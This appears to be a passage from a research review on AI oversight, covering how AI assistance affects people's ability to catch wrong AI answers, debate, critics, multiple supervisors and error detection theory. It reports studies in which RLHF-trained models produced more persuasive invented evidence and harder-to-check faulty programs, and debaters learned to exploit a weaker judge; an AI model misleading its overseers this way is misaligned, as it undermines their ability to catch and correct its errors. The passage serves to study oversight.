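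- Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied people checking facts in AI-written sentences. The figures below cover the 280 sentences on which an AI fact-checker was least confident, and the help consisted of its search results and selected quotations, without its verdict.

The table gives the share of people's answers that were right. Several of the figures follow from counts in the papers.

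| Study and kind of help | AI wrong, no help | AI wrong, with help | AI right, no help | AI right, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, candidate answers | 37% | 21% | 76% | 84% |
| Shi and colleagues, smaller parts | 36% | 22% | 78% | 89% |
| Chanda and colleagues, answer with citations | 52% | 34% | 73% | 90% |
| Rahman and colleagues, single advisor | 61% | 37% | 62% | 84% |
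| Jain and colleagues, evidence only | 62% | 64% | 71% | 79% |

In the first four rows, help from the AI system made people 14 to 24 points less likely to be right when the system was wrong. Overall accuracy can still rise because the system is usually right, and the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But oversight requires the supervisor's verdict to differ between right and wrong answers, and Youden's J measures that difference. If a right final answer counts as agreeing with a correct system or rejecting a wrong one, J for the physicians fell slightly, from 0.26 to 0.23, so their final answers became no better at indicating whether the system was right.

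These figures understate how often people disagreed with a wrong system, because someone can reject its answer and choose another wrong one. Shi and colleagues also selected tasks that models found hard, and they did not randomise the comparison between conditions. Catch rates vary widely with the task. In one of their datasets, unaided committees recognised 90% of the detailed unsafe plans for an AI agent, and help reduced this to 81% or 85%.

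Wrong answers seem to do more harm when they come with convincing evidence. When physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study started with the right answer and the model contradicted it, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. These numbers are small. The physicians also judged for themselves whether the citations were supportive, so errors that were already more persuasive may account for part of the difference.

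The evidence-only help in Jain and colleagues' study is the exception in the table. It made raters more accurate when the AI system was right without making them less accurate when it was wrong. Showing the system's reasoning and verdict as well made raters significantly less accurate when the system was wrong. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, evidence no longer helped, and showing everything, including the system's confidence, made them less accurate than they were working alone.

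### How training changes the catch rate

Training can lower the catch rate, the share of wrong answers that the supervisor rejects, even if the model learns nothing about her. Suppose a model gives the right answer 20% of the time, an error she always catches 50% of the time, and an error she never catches 30% of the time. Her catch rate is about 63%. Training then lowers the probability of each rejected answer. By the softmax formulas for negative-only training, when the caught error has fallen to 5%, the missed error has risen to 70% and the right answer only to 25%. Rejections have fallen by 45 percentage points, but accuracy has risen by only 5. The catch rate is now about 7%, although the supervisor can still detect the same errors as before.

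A model might also learn to make its errors more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examines whether this happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually trains a model to score well with a reward model that imitates human ratings. One language model answered two-choice questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and computing students had ten minutes to judge each program.

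| Task and source of the reward | Errors caught before training | Errors caught after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | 59% | 35% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 53% | 30% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 70% | 52% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three settings, but people approved more of the output. After training, the model's invented evidence was more persuasive. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the tests the students wrote.

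Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, attribute much of this to mistakes in the set-up. The reward models never saw the stories. The language model saw only the beginning of each story, which left about 86 to 88% of the questions unanswerable, so it had little chance to learn to answer correctly. Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment with general preferences, using the full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% instead of staying near 50%. When they shortened the stories again, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

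They did not repeat the human study, so we don't know whether catch rates would fall under the repaired training. The original measurements still describe what happened to those models. A reward model that isn't given the story is like a supervisor who cannot check the answer, so the result is relevant to oversight. But the language model couldn't find the answer either. An AI system with more knowledge than its supervisor could also earn approval by answering correctly, so the experiment probably exaggerates the effect.

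Developers can easily mistake a falling catch rate for rising accuracy. Suppose a system stays 73% accurate, f stays at 5%, and the catch rate falls from 60% to 40%. The supervisor then rejects 14.5% of the answers instead of 20%. A developer who still assumes a catch rate of 60% would calculate that accuracy had risen to 83%. Developers therefore need to remeasure the catch rate after training, using errors from the trained model.

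### Critics that point to errors

An AI critic points out possible faults for the supervisor to check. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker found 60% of 90 mistakes planted in AI research papers. It did best on mathematics and formulas (67%) and worst on cross-references (54%). Human reviewers checked its 316 objections to 60 randomly selected papers and confirmed 263 of them (83%).

Checking an objection is usually easier than finding a fault, so people can remove many of a critic's false alarms. They catch the errors it missed only if they keep looking themselves. Jain and colleagues note that CriticGPT, OpenAI's critic for computer code, outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than it did alone.

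### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Rahman and colleagues found that people picked the right side in 70% of debates, compared with 60% after talking to a single advisor. A supervisor who used a debate to decide whether to reject one side's answer would therefore reject 70% of wrong answers. When an advisor argued only for the answer under review, people rejected 37% of wrong answers.

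Debate also made false rejections more common. Judges in debates were right 70% of the time and rejected 30% of right answers, compared with 16% when an advisor argued for the right answer. Debate verdicts are still more informative, because J (the rejection rate for wrong answers minus the rate for right answers) rises from 0.21 to 0.40. Training on them would still require a correction for false rejections.

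Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a larger gain from debate but a lower final accuracy. They tested people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, but changed little with a single advisor, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. Its final accuracy was less than eight points above the 50% expected from guessing.

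Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Jain and colleagues found that people checking facts were no more accurate after reading two opposing AI arguments than when working alone. Debaters can make arguments that sound good without knowing the truth, and Carro and colleagues cite a study in which debate helped only when the debaters could classify answers better than the judge.

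Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another experiment, training through debate reduced such exploitation compared with ordinary AI feedback. Debate may therefore slow the fall in catch rates without preventing it.

### Several supervisors and shared blind spots

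Adding supervisors helps if they miss different errors. If each of three experts independently catches 44% of errors, as in *EduPanel*, at least one catches a given error 82% of the time. If each independently objects to 10% of right answers, at least one objects to a given right answer 27% of the time. The tradeoff is worthwhile because J, the first rate minus the second, rises from 0.34 for one expert to 0.55 for three.

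But a catch rate of 44% could also mean that every expert recognises the same 44% of errors and misses the rest. Three experts would then catch no more errors than one would. Real groups probably fall between these extremes.

Voting has helped human judges in practice. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. None of their methods for combining AI judges improved accuracy significantly. On the sentences that were hardest for Jain and colleagues' fact-checker, people with evidence were right 75% of the time individually and 85% by majority vote. Majority voting reduces scattered mistakes, but the majority can outvote the one specialist who sees a rare error.

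People seem to add more variety than a second AI model does. Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and models, and 0.60 between those of two models, Sonnet and Gemini. A perfect selector, which picks the right answer whenever either source has it, would be 78 to 79% accurate with a person and a model, and 75% accurate with the two models. But nobody has such a selector, and across 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and assistance, even the selection rule that did best in each test averaged 0.3 points below the better single source.

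AI help can also reduce the variety in errors that it is meant to exploit. In Shi and colleagues' study, people who had help made errors that overlapped more with the model's. Recording a person's judgement before showing any AI advice is a sensible precaution, which Shi and colleagues suggest testing.

Comparing supervisors can reveal some missed errors. If one supervisor catches 100 errors and another independently catches 40 of those, the second supervisor's catch rate is about 40%. Ecologists estimate animal populations from repeated captures in the same way. But if both supervisors catch the same errors, each will appear to catch 100%, however many others they both miss. Agreement between supervisors therefore cannot show that the coverage condition holds.

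### Labelled errors in open-ended language

For free text, a basic question is whether detecting errors requires examples of them, or whether enough correct text would do. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies a detector that has to decide whether a language model ever produces a false statement. The detector has a possibly infinite list of worlds, each with its own set of true statements, and one of these worlds is real. It receives statements that are true in the real world, one at a time, and can check whether the model would produce any particular statement. It succeeds if, after some finite time, its verdict is right and never changes.

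True statements alone are often not enough. Suppose the possible statements carry the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world n, only the first n statements are true, and in one further world all of them are. The model can produce every statement, so it makes errors in every world except the last. The following sequence defeats any detector:

1. Show it statements 1, 2, 3 and so on until it declares the model free of errors. It must do so eventually, because all the statements might be true.
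2. Then repeat the statements it has already seen until it declares that the model makes errors. It must do so eventually, because those statements might be the only true ones.
3. Continue with new statements until it changes its mind again, and keep alternating.

Over time, the detector receives every statement. The full set is consistent only with the world where all the statements are true, yet the detector never settles on a verdict.

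Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection from true statements is possible exactly when the detector could also work out which world is real. Gold and Angluin had already shown that few collections of worlds allow this. The example Karbasi and colleagues give does allow it. The true statements in world i are the multiples of i, so the smallest number shown eventually equals i, which identifies the world.

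The detector can overcome this obstacle if it is given labelled errors. Suppose it instead sees every possible statement in some order, each correctly labelled true or false. It declares that the model makes errors as soon as it finds a statement labelled false that the model would produce. It never declares this of a model without errors. If the model can produce a false statement, that statement eventually appears in the sequence, and the detector's verdict is correct from then on.

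The proof uses only the statements labelled false, so a supervisor who can only reject would be enough. But it assumes that every false statement eventually gets labelled, which is the coverage condition. If the supervisor never rejects the only false statement the model can produce, the detector will classify the model as error-free forever.

A rejected statement proves that the model makes errors, but even with full coverage, the absence of rejections at any finite time does not prove that it makes none. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and whether it can work when some labels are false.

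Suppose a supervisor who makes no false rejections reviews a random sample of 1,000 of the model's answers and rejects none. Then, with 95% confidence, the model's error rate multiplied by the share of errors she catches is below about 0.3%. The error rate is therefore below 0.75% if she catches 40% of errors, and below 3% if she catches 10%. The sample sets no limit on errors that she never catches.
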